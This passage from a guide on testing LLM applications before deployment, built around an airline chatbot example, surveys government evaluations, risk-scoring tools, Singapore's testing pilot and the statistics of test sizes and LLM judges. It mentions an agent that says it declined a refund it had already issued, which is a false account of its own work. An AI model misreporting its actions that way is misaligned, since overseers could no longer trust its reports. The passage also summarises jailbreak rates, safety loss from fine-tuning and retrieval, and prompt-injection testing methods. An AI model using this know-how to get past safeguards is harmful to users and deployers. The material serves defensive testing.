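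Conditions in these tests may differ from the airline's. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and warns that the developer's online service might give different results, especially for safety. In the safety tests, the closed American models kept the filters their developers normally provide, while GLM-5.2 had only its own training as a safeguard. The comparison is fair for an airline that plans to run GLM-5.2 without filters, but adding filters could narrow the gap.

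CAISI also stresses that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals. This matters a great deal for public safety but much less for the airline's own risk, because its customers use the model through a chat window and cannot alter it.

To compare models' overall ability, CAISI borrows a method from exam research. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers, assuming that the probability of a right answer is

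p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI scales its chart so that an extra 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise that model's chance from 50% to about 91%. On this scale, GLM-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The ranking draws on tests of subjects such as coding, science and mathematics, and does not measure whether a model will admit that it does not know the baggage rules.

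Newer evaluations have been narrower. In an assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with about 21% for GLM-5.2. The newest evaluation of an open-weight model on the list of updates from NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, covers GLM-5.3. CAISI published it on 17 September and, as Fasano and colleagues report, judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That finding is relevant to a bank's security team, because attackers can use the model too. These results are of little help to an airline choosing a chatbot.

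That focus follows from the job the government has given its testers. CAISI, which NIST has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also has a mandate to promote American dominance of international standards, so it is not neutral between American and Chinese suppliers. When NIST published CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, the Commerce Secretary called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation found that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A deployer should look for a second source before rejecting a supplier because of such a number, although a political motive for publishing it does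 not make it false.

### Turning the documents into a decision

An airline comparing three models now has cards, grades and government tables that use different scales and leave different gaps. *Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues at IBM, 2024) describes a prototype that turns this kind of information into a recommendation. The paper's example is a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and offers advice.

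A user of the prototype first describes the intended use in a sentence or two. A language model drafts answers to compliance questions, such as what the input will be and whether it includes personal information, and the user corrects them. The model then links the answers to known risks and rates each risk high, medium or low. For the medical chatbot, one risk is toxic output. A system that only picks names and dates out of documents would not need a toxicity check, so the prototype would skip it.

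Next, the prototype looks up how each candidate model did on benchmarks for the risks that matter. Scores from different benchmarks don't mix easily, so it replaces each one with 1 if the model is better than the average of a group of reference models, 0 if it is about average, and −1 if it is worse. The company's policy gives each risk a weight, and the total is the weighted average:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

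where each s is a score, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the airline gives false statements a weight of 0.5, privacy 0.3 and abusive language 0.2. Model A scores 1, 0 and −1 on these risks, for a total of 0.3. Model B scores 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 0.5, and wins. If the airline raised the weight on false statements to 0.7 and cut the others to 0.2 and 0.1, Model A would win by 0.6 to 0.3. The airline's view of what matters decides the result as much as the tests do.

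Reducing scores to three values makes them comparable but discards much of the detail. A model slightly below average and one that fails constantly both receive −1. An average score is also little reassurance if all the reference models are poor at the task.

Facts about how a model was built are scored on the same scale. An approved licence scores 1, an unacceptable one −1, and an unknown one 0. The company uses these scores to exclude models. If it excludes only those that score −1, a developer that admits to a problem with its training data loses the sale, while one that says nothing remains eligible. An airline could avoid rewarding silence by asking questions whenever a score is 0.

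Finally, the prototype recommends guardrails and other steps. It can rerun a benchmark with a filter to estimate how much the filter helps. For some problems, a person has to act, for example by asking the developer about a model's undocumented limits. A risk stays open until someone has carried out the recommended step, assessed it and recorded the result.

Daly and colleagues measured two parts of this process. For the questionnaire, they had a language model invent 42 uses, and people checked the answer key. Each figure below is the share of answers the assistant got right.

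| Type of question | Without worked examples | With worked examples, one answer | With worked examples, several suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-down | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.915 |
| Yes or no | 0.60 | 0.81 | Not measured |
| Free text | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.905 |

An accuracy of 0.73 means that about one drop-down answer in four was wrong. If a form had ten such questions and the errors were independent, the chance of getting all ten right would be only about 4%. The 0.915 figure shows that the assistant found the right answer for most questions, but it counts a suggestion list as correct if the list contained the right answer and no more than two extra options. The experiment did not measure how often a busy employee would pick the right answer from the list.

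The other measurement tested how accurately the prototype extracts facts from technical documents. The researchers used a single document, the model card for one of IBM's own models, and had a language model judge whether the extracted facts matched a list compiled by hand. With the best general-purpose method, 77% of the extracted facts matched the list, and the method found 88% of the facts on it. Some of the unmatched facts were true but irrelevant, and others could be made up.

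The researchers did not test what matters most to a deployer: whether the prototype ranked risks correctly, whether it recommended the right model, or whether companies that followed its advice had fewer incidents. IBM researchers have since released related open-source software, Risk Atlas Nexus, which connects descriptions of risks to benchmarks and suggested remedies. The airline can use a tool like this to organise a desk assessment and record why it chose a model, but the evidence so far does not support letting the tool make the choice.

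### Why results may not carry over to the application

Every source described so far tests a model without the airline's own instructions, documents and tools.

Instructions can affect a model's score even on tasks with a single right answer. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on school mathematics competitions, it used a short prompt from Z.ai with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt, even though it contained no hints. No published result shows how the model behaves with an airline's much longer system prompt.

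Retrieval can weaken a model's safeguards as well as supply outdated facts. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) gave models harmful questions with and without retrieved documents. One small model, Llama 3 8B, gave unsafe answers 9.2% of the time with retrieval, up from 0.3% without it. Even harmless documents could have this effect, so the airline cannot prevent it just by checking its own pages for dangerous content.

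Tools can change a model's behaviour more sharply. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, but when CAISI gave it tools and technical tasks, it built exploits without refusing once. The tests also differed in wording, because CAISI did not state a malicious purpose in the technical tasks, but an attacker would not state one either. So an airline should not assume that a chatbot that refuses to discuss refund fraud will also refuse to process a fraudulent refund that looks routine.

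Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a company's own examples, changes the model itself. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less. One plausible reason is that such data trains the model to answer every request, which works against its earlier training to refuse some.

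An airline that fine-tunes a model on thousands of polite, helpful customer-service transcripts could unknowingly make it more likely to give harmful answers. The original model card would still list a low rate of harmful answers, but that rate was measured before the fine-tuning.

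## How does a deployer test the finished application?

No system card covers an airline's finished application, so the airline has to test it itself. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how to do this before release. The deployer identifies the risks that matter and sets thresholds, tests the application, and then analyses the results to decide whether it is ready. IMDA based the guidelines on tests by more than 30 companies and comments from more than 60.

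### Choosing risks and thresholds

IMDA starts from five common risks: false statements, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and manipulation through prompts. Few organisations have the resources to test for all five in depth. To shorten the list, the deployer writes down how people will use the application, asks which risks arise in each use, and keeps those that could cause legal trouble, damage its reputation, or affect people's safety or prospects.

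IMDA gives the example of an internal medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises on triage (how urgently someone needs care). A summary could leave out an important condition or invent one. Triage advice could be wrong for a patient's symptoms, or could systematically recommend less care for certain groups of patients. Inaccuracy and bias therefore remain risks to test for. IMDA suggests that leaks and manipulation could matter less because outsiders don't use the chatbot, but it still recommends a few simple tests for both.

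That last step calls for some caution, because not every employee may be entitled to see every patient's record, and a referral letter from outside could contain hidden instructions even if all the staff are honest. For the airline's public chatbot, leaks and manipulation belong near the top of the list anyway.

The deployer then decides how thoroughly to test each risk. Failures are more serious if they could hurt vulnerable people or spread to connected systems. They are more likely if the deployer has fine-tuned the model, if users can type anything they like, or if the application produces more text than people can properly review.

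IMDA recommends setting thresholds before testing, so nobody can adjust the pass mark to fit the score. For severe or irreversible harm, the deployer uses a hard gate, which allows no observed failures. IMDA's examples include material that sexually exploits children and dangerous answers about self-harm.

Elsewhere, the deployer can set the threshold by how well people, similar applications, the underlying model or an earlier version perform. The airline could have its call-centre staff answer the same refund questions as the chatbot. If they get 92% right, the chatbot should do at least as well. Other comparisons can mislead, because a new version can improve on a bad one and still be bad, and the chatbot can outperform the underlying model just by having the airline's refund policy.

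If there is nothing to compare with, IMDA suggests basing the threshold on a quick trial of the application, and Goh and colleagues also use early results as a baseline. This is practical for a new kind of product, but a weak application can lead to a threshold that is too low. Someone should at least read the failures from the trial before accepting the threshold.

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, built a testing service called Litmus for other public bodies. Litmus combines a percentage pass mark with requirements that apply whatever the score. It has 1,600 prompts about security, specialised advice, undesirable content and politics. By default, a chatbot passes if 95% of its answers are safe, so it could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. This is less lenient than it sounds, because the prompts are meant to provoke bad answers, which most citizens will never try to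 do. A single piece of harmful specialised advice still requires investigation and a fix.

In the pilot that led to Litmus, Goh and colleagues also combined 1,600 basic prompts with known attack patterns to make 33,600 harder ones. They used these to test how each of two public-facing chatbots performed as the attacks became more sophisticated.

### Tests for four kinds of failure

| Risk | Test set | Main measures | Example of a failure by the airline's chatbot |
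|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Questions with agreed answers, plus some the chatbot should decline | Share of its claims that are correct; share of the needed facts it gives | Promises a refund that the policy rules out |
| Harmful content | Hostile, ambiguous and innocent messages, including long conversations | Share of replies that break the rules; share of innocent requests refused | Assures a passenger that flying soon after surgery is safe |
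| Data leakage | Requests for records of invented customers | Share of attempts that reveal protected data | Shows one passenger another's itinerary |
| Prompt injection | Ordinary tasks combined with known attacks | Share of attacks that succeed; quality of normal work during an attack | Follows an instruction hidden in a receipt |

To test for false statements, the airline needs questions that passengers commonly ask and questions on which a mistake would be costly. Staff can write the answers, or software can draft them from the company's documents for staff to check. A short answer, such as a baggage limit, either matches or doesn't. For a longer one, testers split the reply into separate claims and calculate two figures:

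precision = correct claims in the reply / all claims in the reply

completeness = correct claims in the reply / all claims in the agreed answer

Suppose the agreed answer about bereavement fares contains five facts, and the chatbot makes four claims, three of them correct. Its precision is 75% and its completeness is 60%. If the wrong claim is that passengers can apply after travelling, the airline has the same problem as Air Canada, but neither percentage makes this clear. AI Verify Foundation, IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, gives the medical example of a colonoscopy summary, where a wrong number of polyps might make the whole summary useless, however accurate the rest is.

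When a question has no agreed answer, testers can check whether the company's documents support each claim the chatbot makes. Specialists call this grounding or faithfulness. The foundation warns that some measures only check that the documents don't contradict a claim. If the refund page does not mention fees and the chatbot says there are none, the claim passes that weaker test even though nothing on the page supports it.

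A chatbot should also decline to answer when it doesn't have the information. KnowOrNot, another GovTech tool, tests this by removing pieces of information from a set of documents one at a time and checking whether the model still tries to answer questions that depend on them. The airline could remove the pet policy from a test copy of its documents and ask about flying with a dog. If the chatbot makes up a fee, it will probably also make up answers whenever a real document is missing.

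Real inputs are also messier than most test questions. Resaro, a testing firm, used 400 samples in English and Mandarin to test a financial company's assistant for investigating money laundering. Resaro added realistic faults to 100 of the samples, such as missing values and conflicting numbers.

Public test sets for harmful content, such as AILuminate, cover dangers that most organisations share, but the deployer has to add cases for its own rules, local laws and customers. Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency, runs a chatbot that gives health information to the public. AIDX tested it with about 500 benchmark cases and 700 adversarial prompts, and scored the replies on a five-point scale from full refusal of an inappropriate request to full compliance. AIDX also had an AI agent push the chatbot a little further with each message. This exposed misinformation that built up gradually,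 which single-question tests would have missed.

A chatbot that refused every request would pass a test for harmful content, so IMDA recommends also testing with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a passenger asking whether kitchen knives can go in a checked suitcase. Testers of Changi Airport's chatbot measured, among other things, the share of refused requests that it should have answered.

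The best protection against data leakage is to keep sensitive data away from the application. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also advises treating the system prompt as something outsiders may recover, so it should not contain passwords. Testers can then log in as one invented passenger and ask for another's booking. They can also plant unique phrases in documents that customers should never see; if one appears in a reply, that proves a leak.

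IMDA suggests also counting the times a chatbot tries to answer a request it should refuse but fails. If it gives the wrong address for a stranger, nothing has leaked, but it should not have tried. Guardrails can also work in one language and fail in another, as the testing firm Vulcan found with English and Chinese when it examined a manufacturer's internal chatbot. An airline's passengers write in many languages, so testing in one covers only part of the risk.

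To test for prompt injection, testers can combine questions from the other tests with attack patterns from public collections. To test for hidden instructions, they put a harmless instruction with a visible effect into a sample customer document, then ask the chatbot an ordinary question about the document. If the effect appears, the chatbot has followed the hidden instruction. Attackers change their methods often, so the airline needs to update this test set more often than the others.

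CheckMate, a volunteer-run service in Singapore that checks suspicious WhatsApp messages, worried that attackers would make it label a fraudulent message as genuine. The testing firm Advai first used samples from public collections, including 300 from one and 100 from another, for a quick initial assessment. It then wrote 386 prompts by hand, based on the service's actual work. IMDA reports that these handwritten prompts were essential for finding weaknesses unique to CheckMate.

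### Finding the cause of a failure

All of these are output tests, in which the tester sends the application a message and judges the reply, much as a customer would. Component tests examine the application's parts, either by running each one alone or by switching one off and comparing the results.

IMDA compares retrieval to an open-book exam, in which a student can turn to the wrong chapter or misunderstand the right one. If the airline's chatbot gives a wrong refund rule, its logs should show which passages the search found. If the search found last year's policy, the airline needs to fix its documents. If it found the current policy but the model didn't use it, the airline could revise the system prompt. Even when the answer is correct, the search may have returned irrelevant pages while the model reproduced the rule from its training data. The answer will then be wrong as soon as the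 rule changes.

Filters need the same kind of diagnosis. Suppose a filter scores replies from 0 to 1 for danger and blocks anything above 0.8. If a harmful reply got through with a score of 0.7, lowering the limit below 0.7 would block it, but would also block more harmless replies. If the reply scored 0.1, the filter failed to detect the danger, and the airline needs a different or additional filter.

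At Changi General Hospital, an application summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up for each patient. The testing firm Softserve compared the facts the application extracted with an expert's list. It then ran the extracted facts through the medical guidelines' decision tree to see what the recommendation should have been. An ordinary script could do both checks, and together they show whether a bad recommendation came from misreading the report or misapplying the guidelines.

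Goh and colleagues test only the whole application, partly because a central team can then test many different chatbots in the same way. This is reasonable when deciding whether to release the application, since customers receive only its output. But the team that has to repair a failure also needs to see the intermediate steps, and in four of the 17 cases in Singapore's pilot, the testers complained that the application did not record enough of them. These records are easiest to add while the application is still in development.

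### Benchmarks and red teaming

The airline can repeat a benchmark after every change to see whether the chatbot has become worse. But a benchmark covers only dangers that someone thought of in advance, and it usually tests single messages rather than whole conversations.

Red teaming is better at finding unexpected failures and those that develop over several messages, because testers choose each message according to the last reply. IMDA's definition includes testers who imitate confused but harmless customers as well as those who attack the application. For the airline, a nurse might notice dangerous advice that a security specialist would miss, and a frequent flyer might ask something neither would think of. Testers may have to read distressing material, so IMDA recommends limiting their exposure and giving them support.

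Software can do some of this work. At Changi Airport, the firm PRISM Eval used a program that kept rewriting its prompts in response to the chatbot's answers, across six categories such as misinformation and hate. Another firm, Guardrails AI, simulated different types of traveller to generate large numbers of unusual but innocent questions.

The number of failures a red team finds depends on the team's skill and patience as well as on the chatbot, so it is a poor basis for comparing two applications. The individual failures are more useful, because the airline can add each one to its benchmark, along with some variations, and check that later versions don't repeat it.

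### Who marks the answers?

Simple rules can check some answers, for example by searching replies for anything formatted like a card number. People are better at judging whether advice is misleading, but they cannot read every reply in a large test. Most testers in the Singapore pilot therefore used LLM judges. AI Verify Foundation counts 14 of the 17 cases in its text but 13 in its table.

An LLM judge receives the customer's question, the application's reply and written criteria, and returns a score or verdict. It does not get tired, but it may score longer answers higher or grade the same reply differently on another run. PwC, which builds such judges, warns that one could be biased if it shares a model family with the application, although PwC had not seen this in its own assessments. A judge can also lack necessary facts, so it may approve a fluent but completely wrong answer unless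 the airline gives it the refund policy.

Goh and colleagues advise deployers to "evaluate the evaluator" against human labels. Staff mark a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the airline then compares the two. If the judge keeps accepting invented fees, the airline can rewrite its criteria and compare again on new replies. Starting with a small sample can reveal a faulty judge before it gives thousands of replies a misleadingly terrible score. Even a corrected judge will make some mistakes, which affect how much the airline can conclude from its score.

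### Assessing the results

Finally, the deployer compares the results with the thresholds and then reads the failures. IMDA points out that an application with 99% accuracy may still be unacceptable if the remaining 1% is dangerous. Overall scores can also hide a weak area. If nine in ten test questions are in English and the rest are in Chinese, a chatbot that correctly answers 98% of the English questions and 70% of the Chinese ones still scores about 95%.

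IMDA allows a deployer to change a threshold at this stage if the deployer documents the evidence. The airline might accept more errors in draft replies if an employee will check each one before sending it. It might tighten a threshold if the failures are worse than it expected. Goh and colleagues similarly argue that a poor score does not always rule out release, because measures outside the chatbot, such as requiring users to log in, can make abuse less likely. These reasons for leniency are fair, but a team with a launch date will find them tempting, so someone outside the team should approve any lower threshold.

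The airline should repeat the full set of tests after a significant change to the model, prompt, tools or design. IMDA considers a smaller selection of tests enough for routine reviews. User complaints may reveal subjects that the original questions didn't cover.

### What happened in Singapore's pilot

Much of IMDA's advice comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which it launched with AI Verify Foundation in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations came from Singapore and eight other places. Twelve of the deployers' applications served employees and five served outside users. Each deployer named the risks that concerned it most, and the testers examined some of them.

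| Risk | Applications tested for it | High priority but not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete or unstable answers | 15 | 2 |
| Breach of rules specific to the use | 9 | 2 |
| Unsafe content | 9 | 1 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 | 3 |
| Unfair bias | 5 | 2 |
| Security | 3 | 3 |
| Improper disclosure of data | 3 | 1 |
| Too little transparency for users | 1 | 1 |

All 17 deployers considered inaccuracy a high priority, and nearly all tested for it. Six were seriously concerned about security, but only three tested it. The pilot's short timetable probably explains much of this gap, and a deployer with a launch date faces the same time pressure.

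Most testers used a few hundred test cases, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. In 13 of the 17 cases, participants struggled to find or create suitable test data, so a deployer that budgets only for running tests will underestimate the work. Even a hospital with years of patient records needed experts to relabel some of them before software could use them for testing.

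Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, seven of them in a trial version or with a limited group of users, so the pilot is weaker evidence of what companies do before release than its subject suggests. The organisers did not ask for test results, so they learned how firms chose risks and designed tests, but not how many applications failed or whether the tests prevented any harm. The pilot is a good record of how willing companies test their applications, but it provides little evidence of how well that testing works.

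### How SEEK tested a job-matching feature

AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* describes a more recent test in much greater detail. SEEK owns JobStreet, a recruitment website with a feature that compares a jobseeker's profile with a job advertisement. A language model then explains how well the two match and suggests how the jobseeker could stand out. A false explanation might persuade someone to apply for an unsuitable job, or put them off a good one.

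SEEK hired AIDX to test the feature in 2026. AIDX used a language model to invent profiles of jobseekers in office administration, information technology, and hospitality and tourism, and people checked that the profiles were realistic. SEEK paired the profiles with real, public job advertisements from early April and ran the pairs through a separate copy of its system. AIDX then evaluated the results. The test used no real jobseekers' data, so none left the company.

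To test for false statements, AIDX created 100 jobseeker profiles and 900 variants that described the same qualifications in different words. Testers split each explanation into claims and checked them against the profile. Each jobseeker's score was the share of claims that were true. The case study mentions both a score across all claims and an average across jobseekers, and the two can differ considerably. Suppose one explanation has one true claim out of two and another has eight out of eight. Nine of the ten claims are true, or 90%, but the average of the two explanations' scores is 75%. A deployer should decide in advance which figure its threshold applies to.

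An LLM judge tested consistency by checking whether the explanations were similar for different wordings of the same profile. This can reveal an application that reacts to style rather than substance, but it misses mistakes that the application repeats every time.

AIDX tested for harmful content and manipulation by adding unsuitable text to the profile summary, where users can write freely. A judge scored how far the system followed that text on a scale of 1 to 5, and people checked the scores and the judge's reasons. To test for bias, AIDX produced about 5,000 profiles to see whether details such as race, gender or a prestigious employer changed the output.

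AIDX spent 40 workdays on the work: 12 on understanding the application and agreeing which industries to cover, 18 on profiles and test sets, and ten on analysis and a draft report. SEEK spent another four days preparing the test environment and the code. At eight hours a day, AIDX's share alone was 320 hours, more than three times the upper end of the pilot's usual range. SEEK can adapt the profiles and prompts for later products.

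If a harmful prompt makes the system time out, a careless tester may record that as a successful refusal. Suppose a chatbot refuses 700 of 1,000 harmful prompts, obeys 50 and times out on 250. It scores 95% if the tester counts the timeouts as refusals, but about 93% if the tester leaves them out. With a threshold of 95%, the chatbot would pass only because the timeouts were counted.

The testers also found that strict safeguards could make the advice bland and less useful. When they inserted harmful text, the system often carried on with its task instead of detecting the problem and clearly declining.

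SEEK and AIDX did not test the separate system that decides which jobseekers count as validated and can therefore see the feature. They also did not test for bias by age, nationality, marital status or disability, and the case study is inconsistent about whether they tested for bias by religion. The test covered three sectors, which are a small part of the job market, and used invented profiles, which may be tidier than real ones. Another company could use the case study to plan a similar test, but it contains no scores, so it cannot show that this feature was safe.

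### Before an agent gets access to real systems

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can change a database. IMDA's January guidelines leave most of this problem for later because agents need different tests.

Singapore launched a separate kit for agents on 14 October 2026, after reports of agents acting in unintended ways. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit checks the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step process and a new accreditation programme for outside testing firms. Accreditation could help an airline that cannot easily judge the quality of a testing firm.

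The airline should begin with permissions. A refund agent needs to read the logged-in passenger's booking and request a refund up to a fixed amount, and probably needs nothing else. Ordinary code in the booking system, rather than the system prompt, should enforce those limits. Testers can send the booking system a forbidden request directly, as if someone had already fooled the model. If the system carries it out, the permissions are too broad, however well the model behaves.

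The airline should next list the sources of untrusted input, such as emails, attachments, web pages and results from other tools, which can all contain text written by strangers. It should restrict what the agent can do after reading them, for example by holding any refund the agent requests after reading an attachment. Testers need to check the log of tool requests and the test database as well as the agent's reply, because the agent may say it declined a refund that it has already issued.

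An agent can also produce the right result improperly, such as by opening another passenger's record while issuing a correct refund. Singapore's governance framework for agents recommends testing whether they complete tasks accurately, follow policy and use tools properly, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains.

The framework also calls for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions. A temporary hold on a seat expires by itself, but if the agent cancels a seat on a full flight, another passenger may take it within seconds. Approval is useful only if the employee has enough time and information to reject a bad request. An employee who sees only the refund amount and an "approve" button cannot tell whether the refund is justified. The airline can test this by mixing wrong requests with correct ones on its test system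 and counting how many of the wrong ones staff catch. It should repeat the test after launch, since people who approve hundreds of correct requests may stop reading them.

Finally, the airline should rehearse rollback, which means undoing what the agent has done. This requires a record of each request, the information the agent used and every change it made. Testers should also stop the agent halfway through a task. If the agent cancels a passenger's old flight before securing the new one, an interruption between the two steps leaves the passenger with no seat, so it should secure the new flight first. Some actions cannot be undone, such as emailing one passenger's medical details to another, so the airline has to block such messages or have someone check them before they go out.

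## How much testing is enough, and what does a pass show?

If an airline tests its chatbot on 1,600 questions and finds no dangerous answers, the failure rate is probably low, but it may not be zero. The airline can calculate how high it could still be if the test questions resemble real ones, the results are independent and whoever marks the answers makes no mistakes. None of these conditions holds completely, so the figures below are mostly best cases.

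### What a clean result rules out

Suppose each answer has the same probability p of being dangerous. The probability that one answer is safe is 1 − p, and the probability that n answers in a row are all safe is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of a chatbot's answers are dangerous, 100 tests have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of revealing at least one. The airline would therefore see a perfect result more than a third of the time. It would need about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

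The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result. By convention, the limit is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3 / n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a model passes every test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests. After 1,600 tests without a failure, the limit is 3/1,600, or about 0.19%. A chatbot with that failure rate would give about 1,900 dangerous answers in a million conversations, assuming one answer per conversation.

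| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures per million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,600 | 0.19% | 1,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. This is enough to find common faults, but as the table shows, a model that passes all 50 prompts could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%.

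The true failure rate could be far below the limit, or even zero. Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, a small test gives a high limit even for an excellent chatbot.

### Choosing the number of tests

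The airline can work out how many tests it needs from the number of failures it could tolerate. If it expects a million conversations a year and could accept at most 100 wrong answers about refunds, it needs a failure rate of no more than 0.01%, and about 30,000 tests without a failure to support that figure.

Rare but dangerous topics need fewer tests than this suggests, if the tests focus on them. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about flying after surgery, or 1,000 a year. If the chatbot answers 1,600 varied questions on that topic without a failure, the 0.19% limit applies only to those 1,000 conversations, and the airline should expect at most about two dangerous answers a year. If the airline instead spread the 1,600 questions evenly over everything passengers ask, only one or two would be about flying after surgery.

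Organisations also need enough tests when their pass threshold allows some failures. Suppose the airline requires 95% correct answers, and its chatbot's true accuracy is 93%. With 100 questions, the chatbot would pass by luck about 29% of the time. With 1,600 questions, the size of the Litmus test set described earlier, it would pass about 0.1% of the time.

Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A chatbot with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without a failure. If the team tries up to three times with new questions and stops at the first clean result, the chance rises to about 75%. The airline should therefore keep the results of every attempt. It should also hold back some questions from the team, because a team that fixes each failed answer individually will eventually pass the original test without making the chatbot much safer.

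### Why 10,000 prompts are too few

Two publications from Singapore's testing programme contain a misleading figure for how many prompts a test needs. Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, writes in a guest article in AI Verify Foundation's pilot report that catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts per risk category. A footnote in IMDA's Starter Kit repeats the figure.

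A rate of 0.01% is 0.0001, so the chance that 10,000 prompts reveal at least one failure is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 1 − 0.368 = 63.2%

To find the right number of prompts for a given confidence, set 0.9999^n equal to the chance of missing every failure and solve for n:

| Confidence | Chance of missing every failure | Calculation | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.2% | 36.8% | ln(0.368) / ln(0.9999) | 10,000 |
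| 95% | 5% | ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) | About 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999) | About 92,100 |

The published figure is thus too low by a factor of about nine. The mistake probably comes from treating an average as a certainty. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a test of 10,000 prompts will find one failure on average, but some tests will find two or three and more than a third will find none. Specialists make this mistake too. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) puts the probability of at least one failure in a million queries, at a failure rate of one in a million, at about 1. The correct figure is again about 63%.

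The correction strengthens Mohiuddin's main argument that trying prompts blindly is not a practical way to find very rare failures. But an airline that relied on the published number would be far too confident in a clean result.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Tests this large depend on LLM judges, and when failures are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can give a badly distorted result.

Suppose 1% of the chatbot's answers are bad. The judge catches 90% of the bad answers and correctly clears 98% of the safe ones. In a test with 10,000 answers:

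| | Number of answers | Flagged by the judge | Cleared by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Safe answers | 9,900 | 198 | 9,702 |
| Total | 10,000 | 288 | 9,712 |

The judge flags 2.88% of the answers, almost three times the true failure rate, and only 90 of its 288 flags (31%) are correct. Safe answers are so common that wrongly flagging 2% of them produces more flags than the real failures do.

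If the airline knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can recover the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the standard correction, which comes from medical screening:

true failure rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.0088 / 0.88, or 1%.

The airline has to estimate the judge's two error rates from answers that people have also marked, and these estimates are uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that accounts for this uncertainty. Suppose staff mark 200 bad answers and 200 safe ones, and find the error rates given above. The formula then gives a 95% interval of zero to about 3% for the chatbot's failure rate, even though the judge has marked 10,000 answers. If staff mark 2,000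 safe answers instead of 200, the interval narrows to between about 0.2% and 1.8%.

When failures are rare, staff should mark many more safe answers than bad ones, because a small error in the false alarm rate affects almost every answer in the test. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest of the work.

The correction works poorly with a weak judge. If a judge catches 30% of bad answers and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, the denominator is only 0.1, so a one-percentage-point error in the flag rate becomes a ten-point error in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable as the denominator shrinks.

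A more direct option for an airline with a hard gate is to have people read every flagged answer. In the example, they would discard 198 false alarms and find 90 real failures, but would still miss the ten that the judge cleared. Missed failures also weaken a clean result. If the judge catches 90% of failures and staff find that every flag in a test of 1,600 answers is a false alarm, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.19% to 3 / (0.9 × 1,600), or 0.21%. If the judge catches only 22%, the limit would be about 0.85%.

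*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared automatic checks of a Singapore coffee brand's ordering chatbot with people's close reading of the conversations. In one batch, the automatic checks caught two of the nine recurring faults that people found. With so few faults, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 6% to 55%.

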